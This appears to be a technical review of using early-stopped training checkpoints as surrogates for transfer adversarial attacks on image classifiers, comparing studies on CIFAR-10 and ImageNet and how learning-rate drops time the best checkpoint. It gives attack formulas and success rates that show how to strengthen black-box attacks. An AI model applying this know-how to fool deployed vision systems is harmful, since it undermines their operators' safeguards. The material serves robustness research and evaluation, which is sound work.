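# Early training checkpoints as surrogate models for transferable adversarial examples

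## Background: surrogate models, transfer attacks and training schedules

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the alteration is a small change to pixel values that makes the model assign the wrong label. A person would usually see no difference between the two versions. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that images computed to mislead one neural network often misled another, even when the second network had a different number of layers or had trained on entirely different pictures.

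One of their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered digits until a network with two hidden layers of 200 units misclassified all of them, then tested the same digits on a network with layers of 100 units, which got 20.3% wrong. When they altered digits to fool the smaller network instead, the larger one got only 6.6% wrong. The alterations differed a little in size, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some networks make better surrogates than others.

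Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. This property, called transferability, makes it possible to attack a network without inspecting it. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, whose weights are fully available, and then tries them on the target model, a separately trained network. Several studies since 2020 have found that a network saved partway through training is often a better surrogate than the same network at the end of training.

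### The threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's knowledge, goals and permitted actions. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the transfer setting as one where the attacker has no access to the target's parameters or gradients and sends it no queries while making the examples. The ban on queries rules out the other main way of attacking a hidden model, which is to submit many slightly different images and learn from the outputs.

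*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), the most detailed study of early-stopped surrogates, also assumes that the attacker does not know the target's architecture. It lets the attacker train the surrogate on the same data as the target, as related work generally does. The surrogate's architecture can still match the target's by chance, as it does for one of the ten targets on each dataset, though the weights are trained independently.

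An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. A budget of 4/255 means that no value may change by more than 4 on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Assuming that the surrogate and target share training data favors the attacker. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four commercial image-recognition services. An attacker on such a service knows neither its training data nor its training procedure, and the service may use different labels from the surrogate and return several at once. Transfer attacks performed poorly on average, and some laboratory findings about which surrogates work best did not carry over. Laboratory success rates are therefore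 stronger evidence about how trained networks resemble one another than about the danger to a deployed product.

### Datasets and target networks

Most of the experiments use one of two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes. The standard 2012 version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and networks typically take crops of 224 by 224 pixels as input. Training on CIFAR-10 takes far less compute, so researchers can train many surrogates on it, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) left it out of *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* because they considered transfer on small datasets well solved.

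The target networks come mainly from five families. The first four are convolutional, meaning that they slide small learned filters across the image.

- **VGG** networks are plain stacks of layers, mostly with filters of 3 by 3 pixels.
- **ResNet** networks have shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output; He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced them to make very deep networks trainable.
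- **DenseNet** networks pass the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block.
- **Inception** networks run several branches side by side within a block and join the results.
- **Vision transformers**, such as ViT and Swin, cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another through a mechanism called attention.

The number in a name like ResNet-50 usually gives the count of layers. The mix of targets affects any average a study reports. Gubri and colleagues use ten CIFAR-10 targets, all of them convolutional, and four are ResNets or close relatives. Two of their ten ImageNet targets are vision transformers. An average over either list therefore mostly reflects transfer between convolutional networks.

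### The basic iterative method

Training a network adjusts its weights to lower the loss $J(x, y)$, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the true label $y$ of image $x$. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x J$, gives the direction in which to change each pixel value.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a fast method, which moves every pixel value by the full budget at once, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single jump with many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. This is the basic iterative method, BIM, which other papers call I-FGSM:

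$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\right) \right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the clipping function keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value and between 0 and 255.

Gubri and colleagues use a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps, each one tenth of the budget. On the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is 4 and each step is 0.4. For example, if one colour value of a pixel starts at 120, it can end anywhere from 116 to 124. The signs below are hypothetical signs of its gradient.

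| Step | Sign of gradient | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 120.4 | 120.4 |
| 2 | + | 120.8 | 120.8 |
| 3 | − | 120.4 | 120.4 |
| 4 to 12 | + each time | 124.0 at step 12 | 124.0 |
| 13 | + | 124.4 | 124.0 |
| 14 | − | 123.6 | 123.6 |

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. The sign for a given pixel can change between steps because the loss depends on all the pixels jointly, and the others are changing too. Fifty steps of 0.4 add up to 20, five times the budget of 4, so a pixel value can reach one edge of its allowed range and then the other.

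All these gradients come from the surrogate, and BIM can fit the surrogate too closely. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), the one-step method fooled its surrogate, an Inception v3 network, 72.3% of the time and a separate Inception v4 network 28.2% of the time. BIM fooled the surrogate every time but the Inception v4 network only 22.8% of the time, so success on the surrogate is a poor guide to success on a target.

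BIM now has many refinements. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred transfer attacks of all kinds. A plain attack has an advantage for studying checkpoints, though. If the attack, the images and the targets stay the same, a difference in success between two checkpoints reflects the surrogate's weights.

### How a success rate is computed

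The success rate of a set of $N$ adversarial examples against a target $f$ is the share that the target misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{Success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

$\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If a target mislabels 562 of 1,000 examples, the rate is 56.2%.

Gubri and colleagues choose the 1,000 images only from test images that all their targets classify correctly. On a random sample, an attack that changed nothing would have a 10% success rate against a target with 90% accuracy, and a higher one against a less accurate target. With their selection, unaltered images score zero against every target, and all targets are tested on the same images. However, the sample leans towards easy images. An early checkpoint of the surrogate may also misclassify some of the originals, because the selection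 requires only the targets to be correct.

When about half the adversarial examples succeed, sampling a thousand images gives the success rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, although comparing two checkpoints on the same images reduces this error. The surrogate adds further variation, because training runs from different random starts end with different weights. Gubri and colleagues therefore repeat each CIFAR-10 experiment three times, with a newly trained surrogate and a new sample of images each time.

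Success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the perturbation budgets match. Wang and colleagues use a budget of 16/255 with ten steps. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, BIM succeeded in 99.6% of cases on the surrogate itself, 36.5% on VGG-16, 17.7% on Inception v3, 15.7% on Swin and 7.5% on ViT. Even with this large budget, plain BIM is weak against targets with different architectures, which is where a better surrogate has the most room to help.

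### Training, checkpoints and step decay

A network starts with random weights and improves them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the procedure draws a small batch of training images, computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $w$, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_w J(x_i, y_i; w)$$

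Here $m$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step length. The method is called "stochastic" because each batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set.

An epoch is one pass through the training set. It takes about 390 steps on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, and about 5,000 on ImageNet with batches of 256. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a given epoch. Saving one adds almost no computation, so a run of 150 epochs can supply 150 candidate surrogates.

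The learning rate rarely stays constant. Large steps make quick progress at first but later keep overshooting, and smaller steps then let the loss fall further. Step decay divides the rate by a constant, usually 10, at fixed epochs. Gubri and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models with a rate of 0.1 for the first 50 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. Their ImageNet runs last 90 epochs, with drops at epochs 30 and 60.

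Other papers put the learning-rate drops elsewhere. *Weighted Residuals for Very Deep Networks* (2016) follows a common CIFAR-10 recipe of 64,000 steps, with drops after 32,000 and 48,000, or roughly epochs 82 and 123 out of 164. Epoch 60 comes before the first drop in this recipe but after it in the other, so an epoch number means little without the schedule. A checkpoint taken at epoch 60 of a long run also differs from a network trained to the end of a 60-epoch schedule, which would have been through all its drops.

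Many of these networks also contain batch normalization (BN) layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. A BN layer takes one activation, that is, one number computed inside the network, and looks at its values across the current batch. It subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learns along with its other weights:

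$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

The small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. If the values in a batch of four are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the variance $\sigma^2$ is also 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. After training, the layer uses fixed estimates of the mean and variance over the training data, so an image's output no longer depends on the rest of the batch. One explanation of the checkpoint effect links BN to the use of non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

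### Early stopping in the usual sense

Early stopping was used to improve accuracy on new images long before it was used in attacks. A network that trains for long enough can begin to fit chance patterns in its training images, and its error on new images may then rise while its training loss still falls. The usual remedy is to set some images aside, measure the error on them at intervals, and stop training, or return to the best checkpoint, once that error no longer improves.

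Early stopping for a surrogate uses a different criterion, the success rate of its adversarial examples on other networks, and the two criteria can lead to different stopping points. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 surrogate's accuracy was still increasing at the end of training, while the success rate of its adversarial examples was falling. They measured accuracy on the images they used for the attack, all of which the target networks classify correctly, rather than on the full test set. Under the ordinary rule, accuracy on those images would have been a reason to continue training.

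Zhao and colleagues use the phrase in another sense. They advise researchers to "early stop" certain attacks, because those attacks reach their best transfer within about ten steps and further steps may harm it. This limits the number of changes to the image while the surrogate's weights stay fixed. Stopping the surrogate's training early changes the weights, and the attack can still run for its full 50 steps.

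## How much better early checkpoints transfer, by dataset and target

Gubri and colleagues, who made the most detailed measurements, found that adversarial examples from an early checkpoint fooled CIFAR-10 targets about 14 percentage points more often than examples from the same network at the end of training. The gain on ImageNet was about 2 points, and there was no clear gain against vision transformers. An earlier study, from 2020, found larger gains on both datasets, but it used a larger perturbation budget and mostly different surrogates.

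### The 2020 measurements

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained five CIFAR-10 surrogates for 90 epochs each and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. The architectures were ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet (the first Inception network), SENet-18 (a ResNet that also learns how much weight to give each filter) and MobileNetV2 (a small network designed for phones). The targets were separately trained networks with the same five architectures. Every surrogate attacked every target, so most pairs differed in architecture.

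They compared intermediate checkpoints with the "fully trained" surrogate, defined as the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out images, which fell between epochs 80 and 89 for every network. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This equals 12.75/255, about three times the 4/255 that Gubri and colleagues use by default.

Miller and Vosoughi tested whether early surrogates fool only networks that are also early in training. They took every third checkpoint of two ResNet-18 networks, thirty in all, and tried the adversarial examples from each surrogate checkpoint on each target checkpoint. Surrogates from roughly epochs 20 to 40 did best against almost every target checkpoint, so the best surrogate depended little on the target's stage of training.

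The main comparison covered several attacks, because a better surrogate might help only a crude attack. BIM follows the sign of the latest gradient alone. MI-FGSM, the momentum method of Dong and colleagues, keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and follows the sign of that:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right\}$$

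Miller and Vosoughi set the decay $\mu$ to 0.9. Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over three steps are +1, +1 and −1 (real values are much smaller). BIM would move the value up twice and then down. MI-FGSM's running total goes from 1 to 1.9 to 0.71, so it moves the value up all three times. This helps the attack pass over small local peaks in the surrogate's loss, which other networks may not share.

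The intermediate level attack (ILA) starts from an adversarial example made by another attack. That example has shifted the activations at some inner layer of the surrogate, and ILA changes the image further to push them farther in the same direction. Miller and Vosoughi called ILA the state of the art for transfer without queries. They ran ten steps of BIM or MI-FGSM and then ten of ILA. They tried every layer of each surrogate and kept the best one, so the comparison was fair to ILA. A fifth method, TAP, pushes the inner activations of the altered image as far as it can from those of the original.

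The reported figures are each target's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means better transfer. Subtracting the accuracy from 100 gives the success rate. The attacks covered every test image, including the roughly 5% that the targets already get wrong, which raises all the success rates slightly. The success rates below are for the ResNet-18 surrogate, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 targets.

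| Attack | Fully trained surrogate | Best intermediate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 74.8% | 96.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 81.4% | 97.0% |
| BIM, then ILA | 88.4% | 96.7% |
| MI-FGSM, then ILA | 87.9% | 96.6% |
| TAP | 76.4% | 86.0% |

In this experiment, choosing a better checkpoint improved the attack more than any of the refinements to BIM. Momentum and ILA add a lot to plain BIM on the fully trained surrogate, but almost nothing on the early checkpoint, because BIM alone already reaches 97% there.

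Miller and Vosoughi's main claim is that MI-FGSM on the early checkpoint beats ILA-enhanced MI-FGSM on the fully trained one by seven to ten percentage points, but their gains on individual targets range from 8.1 points on DenseNet-121 to 11.5 on GoogLeNet. Every target's accuracy fell below 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes.

That margin is smaller when the comparison is with the best fully trained surrogate. ResNet-18 was the best of the five surrogates when stopped early, but not when fully trained. In their supplementary material, Miller and Vosoughi use the target networks as surrogates against one another. The best fully trained alternative, DenseNet-121 attacked with BIM followed by ILA, succeeded 92% to 94% of the time against the other four. The early ResNet-18 did better on all four with a simpler attack, MI-FGSM, but only by about 2 to 4 points.

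On ImageNet, they repeated the experiment with MI-FGSM and the same five architectures. The gain, again averaged over five targets, now varied greatly from one surrogate to another.

| ImageNet surrogate | Fully trained | Intermediate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| SENet-18 | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.1% | 90.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.9% | 77.6% |

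The ImageNet targets misclassify between a quarter and a third of the images before any attack, so these rates are higher than they would be if those images were excluded. The differences between the two columns are more informative. The rate rose by about 10 points on DenseNet-121 and by fewer than 4 on ResNet-18, but did not rise on MobileNetV2.

MobileNetV2 also showed the weakest effect on CIFAR-10. Its surrogate finished ImageNet training at 66.1% accuracy, while the target with the same architecture reached 71.9%, the widest such gap among the five architectures. The effect may be weak because the surrogate had less room to decline after its best checkpoint. Miller and Vosoughi instead favor an explanation based on the shape of MobileNetV2's loss. Any explanation of the checkpoint effect has to allow for how weak it is in this architecture.

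### A fully trained copy is not the worst case

A common way to test how well a network resists transfer attacks is to train a second copy with the same architecture and recipe, compute adversarial examples on the copy, and count how many fool the original. The original's accuracy on these examples would be a lower limit on its accuracy under transfer attack if no outside attacker could have a better surrogate than the copy. Miller and Vosoughi argue that this assumption is wrong and trace it to Madry and colleagues' work on adversarial training.

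BIM examples from a fully trained ResNet-18 reduced a separate ResNet-18's accuracy to 22.4%, while examples from the early checkpoint reduced it to 2.2%. A developer who tested only with the fully trained model would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack tenfold, even though attacking with the early checkpoint requires less training and no extra knowledge.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that an early checkpoint can beat a fully trained surrogate with the target's architecture, even when the checkpoint's own architecture is different. Its ImageNet results give this little support. Of the twenty pairs in which the surrogate and target differ in architecture, the early checkpoint beat the fully trained same-architecture surrogate in only one, when ResNet-18 attacked SENet-18. When the early checkpoint shared the target's architecture, it beat the fully trained surrogate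 for four of the five architectures, with MobileNetV2 again the exception. The practical lesson for ImageNet is to test against several checkpoints of the same-architecture surrogate, not just the final one.

The effect also disappeared in adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist adversarial images by training on them. Miller and Vosoughi trained two ResNet-18 networks this way. Each classified about 80% of clean images correctly and about 41% under a direct 20-step BIM attack. Intermediate checkpoints of the first network had no advantage in fooling the second. The effect did appear to some degree in networks trained only on one-step adversarial images, which iterative attacks could still defeat. Both the surrogate and the target were robust, so the experiment does not show whether an early checkpoint of an ordinary network would be a better surrogate against a robust target.

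### A second group finds the same curve

In 2021, Benz, Zhang and Kweon reported the same pattern in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, while studying which features a network learns first. Early stopping was one of two ways they tried to make a better surrogate. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested adversarial examples from successive epochs on five black-box targets. Success rose very sharply in the early epochs, then declined gradually for the rest of training. Their supplementary material describes a similar rise and gradual fall for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

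Both results appear as graphs without a table of values, so they show the shape of the effect more clearly than its size. If the rise is steep and the fall slow, an attacker who stops training somewhat too late loses little of the benefit, but one who stops much too early may lose most of it. A slow decline also makes it less likely that the 2020 result came from one lucky checkpoint, since it means that many neighbouring checkpoints also beat the last one.

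### The gain target by target

Gubri and colleagues posted their study in April 2023 and revised it in February 2024. Its comparison of early-stopped and fully trained surrogates is cleaner than the 2020 comparison in two ways.

Miller and Vosoughi report the best intermediate checkpoint, which gives early stopping a small advantage if the same targets both pick the checkpoint and measure its success. Gubri and colleagues avoided this by choosing their checkpoint with a separate set of images and a separate set of target networks before testing it on the ten targets they report. They also matched the training recipes, training their CIFAR-10 surrogate and targets with the same settings for 150 epochs, while Miller and Vosoughi trained their surrogates for 90 epochs and their CIFAR-10 targets for 350.

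In the main comparison of surrogate-training methods, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 56.06% for the fully trained network and 70.16% for the early checkpoint. On ImageNet, the averages were 17.81% and 19.97%, respectively. Reaching the early checkpoint took 0.36 times the computation of full training on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 times on ImageNet. These ratios exclude the computation needed to find the right checkpoint.

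The same paper's comparison with methods that flatten the loss surface gives somewhat different figures. On CIFAR-10, the averages are 56.6% for full training and 67.7% for the best epoch, a gain of 11 points rather than 14. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, the figures are 13.3% and 14.5%. A safer estimate for ResNet surrogates at this budget is therefore a gain of 11 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 to 2 points on ImageNet.

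Results differ widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the table below gives the fully trained surrogate's success rate, followed by the early checkpoint's. The CIFAR-10 average covers nine targets because the paper's breakdown by target omits the tenth, ConvMixer.

| Target | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| VGG13 | 9.6 → 12.7 | 27.8 → 45.5 | 64.2 → 89.1 |
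| ResNet-50 | 44.7 → 46.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 97.4 → 99.6 |
| Average of nine | 26.8 → 30.2 | 57.4 → 71.0 | 84.4 → 96.1 |
| **ImageNet** | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 → 23.8 | 44.5 → 51.5 | 77.5 → 82.0 |
| ViT-B | 1.1 → 1.1 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 3.7 → 3.6 |
| Swin-S | 1.4 → 1.5 | 3.3 → 2.7 | 6.7 → 5.9 |
| Average of ten | 7.3 → 8.6 | 17.7 → 19.8 | 35.4 → 38.2 |

At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the early checkpoint helped most against the targets that were hardest to fool. Transfer success rose by about 18 points against VGG13, VGG19 and Inception v3, and by 6.6 points against ResNet-50, the easiest target. The improvement is largest where the surrogate and the target differ most, which should encourage an attacker who does not know the target's architecture.

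The pattern is reversed on ImageNet. The largest gain at 4/255 was 7 points, against the ResNet-50 target, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. The gain against the other nine targets averaged 1.5 points.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogate and the ResNet-50 target have the same architecture and training recipe, so the fully trained surrogate is the copy a developer would use in a robustness test. Adversarial examples made with it fooled the target 81.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for those made with its early checkpoint. This confirms that the copy is not the worst case, though the gap is much smaller than in the 2020 experiment.

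### How reliable the small ImageNet gain is

A difference of 2 points on ImageNet could be noise. Gubri and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with newly trained surrogates but did not do this for ImageNet, so the ImageNet figures do not include the variation between training runs.

However, the early checkpoint did better against all eight convolutional ImageNet targets at all three budgets. These twenty-four comparisons share one pair of checkpoints, so they are far from independent, but random error in the sample of images would rarely produce such a consistent result. Miller and Vosoughi also found gains on ImageNet for four of five surrogates. Together, the two studies best support a small positive effect on transfer between convolutional networks.

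The data show no effect for the two vision transformers. The fall from 3.3% to 2.7% against Swin-S is a change from 33 to 27 images out of 1,000, and the rise against ViT-B is from 18 to 22. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Over the full course of training, success against both transformers levels off towards the end, whereas it declines against the other eight targets.

The surrogate's architecture may explain part of the gap between the 2020 and 2023 results on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues used ResNet surrogates. In Miller and Vosoughi's ImageNet experiment, ResNet-18 was among the surrogates that gained least, and DenseNet-121 gained about three times as much. Neither study compared DenseNet and ResNet-50 surrogates under the same conditions, so the 2-point figure should not be taken to represent ImageNet as a whole.

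### Budgets, floors and ceilings

An early checkpoint can add little to the success rate when the fully trained surrogate already succeeds on nearly every image. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at 8/255, the fully trained surrogate succeeded 97.4% of the time and the early checkpoint 99.6%. That gain of 2.2 percentage points reduced the number of images on which the attack failed from 26 in 1,000 to 4.

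The gain is also small when the budget is too low for more than a few examples to succeed, because few images are close enough to being misclassified for a better surrogate to make a difference. VGG13 is near this limit at 2/255, where its gain is 3.1 points. The gain grows to 17.7 points at 4/255 and 24.9 at 8/255, because VGG13 is hard enough to fool that the success rate has not yet reached its ceiling. For ResNet-50, the gain rises from 1.4 to 6.6 points and then falls to 2.2. A study that tested only one budget could therefore find either a small or a large difference between these two targets, depending on the budget.

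Floor and ceiling effects do not explain everything in the table. At 2/255, the fully trained surrogate fooled the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 44.7% of the time, far from either limit, yet the early checkpoint added only 1.4 points. The early checkpoint seems to need a certain perturbation budget before its advantage appears.

Nor does a floor explain why ImageNet gains are smaller. For a fair comparison, one can pick out targets that the fully trained surrogate fools about half the time on each dataset:

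- On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Inception v3 went from 49.4% to 66.8% and ResNet-18 from 57.9% to 73.3%, gains of 17 and 15 points.
- On ImageNet at 8/255, three relatives of ResNet-50 started between 51% and 55% and gained only about 4 points each.

The early checkpoint helped far less on ImageNet, even though the attack there had twice the budget and the same room to improve. The dataset, the length of training or the networks must weaken the effect.

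The early checkpoint's adversarial examples rarely fooled the vision transformers, even at a perturbation budget of 8/255. One comparison suggests that the choice of surrogate is responsible. At that budget, examples from a ResNet-50 trained on very slightly perturbed images fooled ViT-B 38.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for those from the early checkpoint. Examples from a convolutional surrogate can therefore transfer to a transformer, but stopping ordinary training early was not enough to achieve this.

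### Conditions that the studies did not vary

All three studies used convolutional surrogates for their checkpoint comparisons, so they don't show whether vision transformers also become worse surrogates late in training. This matters in practice because researchers now routinely use transformers as surrogates. For example, *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) computes its attacks on four vision transformers and tests them on seven transformers and six convolutional networks. Running such a test with successive checkpoints of the surrogates would show whether the effect is specific to convolutional networks or occurs in training generally.

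The measurements also cover only untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues point out that many directions of change, including random ones, can make a network give some wrong label, but forcing one chosen label requires a specific direction. The gain in untargeted success therefore does not show whether early checkpoints also improve targeted attacks.

In each experiment, the surrogate and its targets shared a training set. If an attacker trained the surrogate on different images, the mismatch could reduce transfer by more than the few points gained from using an early checkpoint. Defended targets have also received little attention. Wang and colleagues recommend testing transfer attacks on a varied set of convolutional networks, vision transformers and defences, but Gubri and colleagues tested no defended networks, and the only ones Miller and Vosoughi tested were those they had trained adversarially.

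A brief search found no replications from 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. Gubri and colleagues credit two further manuscripts from 2021, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Nitin, with the observation that early stopping helps.

Using early checkpoints as surrogates has not become standard practice, even among researchers who study surrogate training. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) trains its CIFAR-10 surrogates for "sufficient epochs", reasoning that an inaccurate network makes a poor surrogate. This holds for the first few epochs, when a network has learned very little, but late in training accuracy can rise while transfer falls, as happened with Gubri and colleagues' ResNet-50.

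## When the peak comes: epochs, learning-rate schedules and the choice of checkpoint

With step decay, the best surrogate usually appears within a few epochs of a drop in the learning rate. Changing when the drop occurs shifts this peak, and training without a drop produces no peak. An attacker can therefore guess roughly which checkpoint to use from the training schedule, then refine the guess by testing adversarial examples from different checkpoints on other networks, without querying the target.

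### Where the best epochs fall

Gubri and colleagues attacked with every checkpoint of a ResNet-50 surrogate and recorded the most successful epoch for each target. On CIFAR-10, the best epoch for all ten targets was between 51 and 55, just after the first learning-rate drop at epoch 50. The best epoch varied this little even between targets as different as VGG13 and DenseNet-201, so the timing must depend mainly on how the surrogate was trained. Success also jumped after the drop at epoch 100, but not as high.

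On ImageNet, the learning rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60. Some convolutional targets were easiest to fool with the checkpoint from epoch 31 or 35, and others with the one from epoch 62 or 67. Success against the two vision transformers levelled off at a low rate after the drop at epoch 60, without a clear peak.

The later drop works better for some ImageNet targets but for none of the CIFAR-10 targets, and the reason is not obvious. Perhaps 30 epochs are too few for a network to converge on ImageNet, which would leave more for the later drop to improve.

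The 2020 curves came from a similar schedule. Miller and Vosoughi trained for 90 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 30 and 60, starting from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. They then retrained the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with starting rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. In each case the best epoch was between 30 and 35 or between 60 and 65, so ordinary early stopping, at epoch 80 or later, would have trained the network for at least 15 epochs too long. Intermediate checkpoints also kept their advantage at every batch size the pair tried, from 32 to 512.

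One of their results fits this pattern less well. When they tested ResNet-18 checkpoints against one another, the good surrogates came from roughly epochs 20 to 40, a range that starts about ten epochs before the first learning-rate drop. The start of the range is approximate, but it suggests that a network can be a better surrogate than its fully trained version even before the learning rate drops.

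The training schedule behind the 2021 curve is uncertain. Benz and colleagues list two recipes for CIFAR-10. Their standard recipe runs for 300 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and drops once, at epoch 200. Their ResNet-50 recipe runs for 350 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops at epochs 150 and 250. They do not state outright which recipe they used for the ResNet-18 in their transfer experiment, and their description of the curve does not mention the learning rate.

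| Surrogate | Epochs | Rate drops at | Best epochs for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubri and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 150 | 50, 100 | 51 to 55 |
| Gubri and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 90 | 30, 60 | 31 or 35; 62 or 67 |
| Miller and Vosoughi, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, four starting rates | 90 | 30, 60 | 30 to 35 or 60 to 65 |
| Benz and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Not stated | Not stated | After a sharp early rise |

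### Moving the drop

These observations alone cannot show that the drop causes the peak. In a standard CIFAR-10 run, the checkpoint at epoch 52 is moderately trained and also comes just after a drop, and either could make it a good surrogate.

Gubri and colleagues varied the epoch of the learning-rate drop to test whether the drop or the amount of training determines when transferability peaks. They trained five surrogates at a rate of 0.1 until epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, then at 0.01 for the rest of the run. A sixth kept a constant rate of 0.1. All the surrogates should have peaked at about the same epoch if the amount of training determined the timing, whereas each peak should have followed its own drop if the drop did.

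For each target, success peaked after the surrogate's learning rate dropped, whenever the drop came. The peaks were similar in height for drops at epochs 50, 75, 100 and 125. The peak was smaller for the drop at epoch 25, which Gubri and colleagues attribute to the network still being in its initial phase of rapid improvement. With a constant learning rate, success rose at first and then levelled off without peaking.

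The surrogate whose learning rate dropped at epoch 125 became about as good as the best checkpoint of the standard run, even though it had trained for more than twice as long. This is strong evidence that the drop matters more than the number of epochs. Calling these checkpoints "early" is therefore slightly misleading, because they come early in the low-rate phase of training, which may begin late in the run.

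In the constant-rate run, success did not fall during 150 epochs at a rate of 0.1. The later decline in the standard run therefore seems to depend on continued training at a reduced rate, not on long training alone. The drop also coincides with a fall in sharpness, which is the starting point of the loss-surface explanation.

The experiment does not show whether the change in learning rate matters or only the low rate that follows it. A run at a constant 0.01 would help distinguish these two possibilities. If success also rose and then fell in that run, a low rate alone would be enough to produce a peak.

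The evidence on this is mixed. If the ResNet-18 of Benz and colleagues followed their standard recipe, its learning rate stayed at 0.01 for the first 200 epochs, so its early rise in transferability came without any drop in the rate. But the surrogate that Miller and Vosoughi trained from a starting rate of 0.01 did best just after a scheduled drop. Both results would make sense if a drop quickly improves transferability whatever the current rate, and continued training at a low rate then gradually removes the benefit. No experiment has tested this directly.

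The single-drop runs all used the same architecture, dataset and drop size. Dividing the learning rate by 2 instead of 10 might produce a smaller peak, or none.

### Smooth schedules and other optimizers

Many training recipes now lower the learning rate gradually. Cosine decay is a common choice. It often follows a warm-up, a short period in which the rate climbs from near zero to its maximum. With a maximum rate of $\eta_{max}$ and $T$ epochs of decay, the rate $t$ epochs after the warm-up is

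$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

With cosine decay, no single epoch stands out as the place to look for a peak, because the learning rate falls gradually. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* trains its CIFAR-10 surrogates for 200 epochs, with ten epochs of warm-up and a maximum rate of 0.1. If the rate follows a cosine to zero over the other 190 epochs, it passes 0.05 at epoch 105, 0.01 at about epoch 161 and 0.001 at about epoch 188. The standard step schedule covers the same range in two drops.

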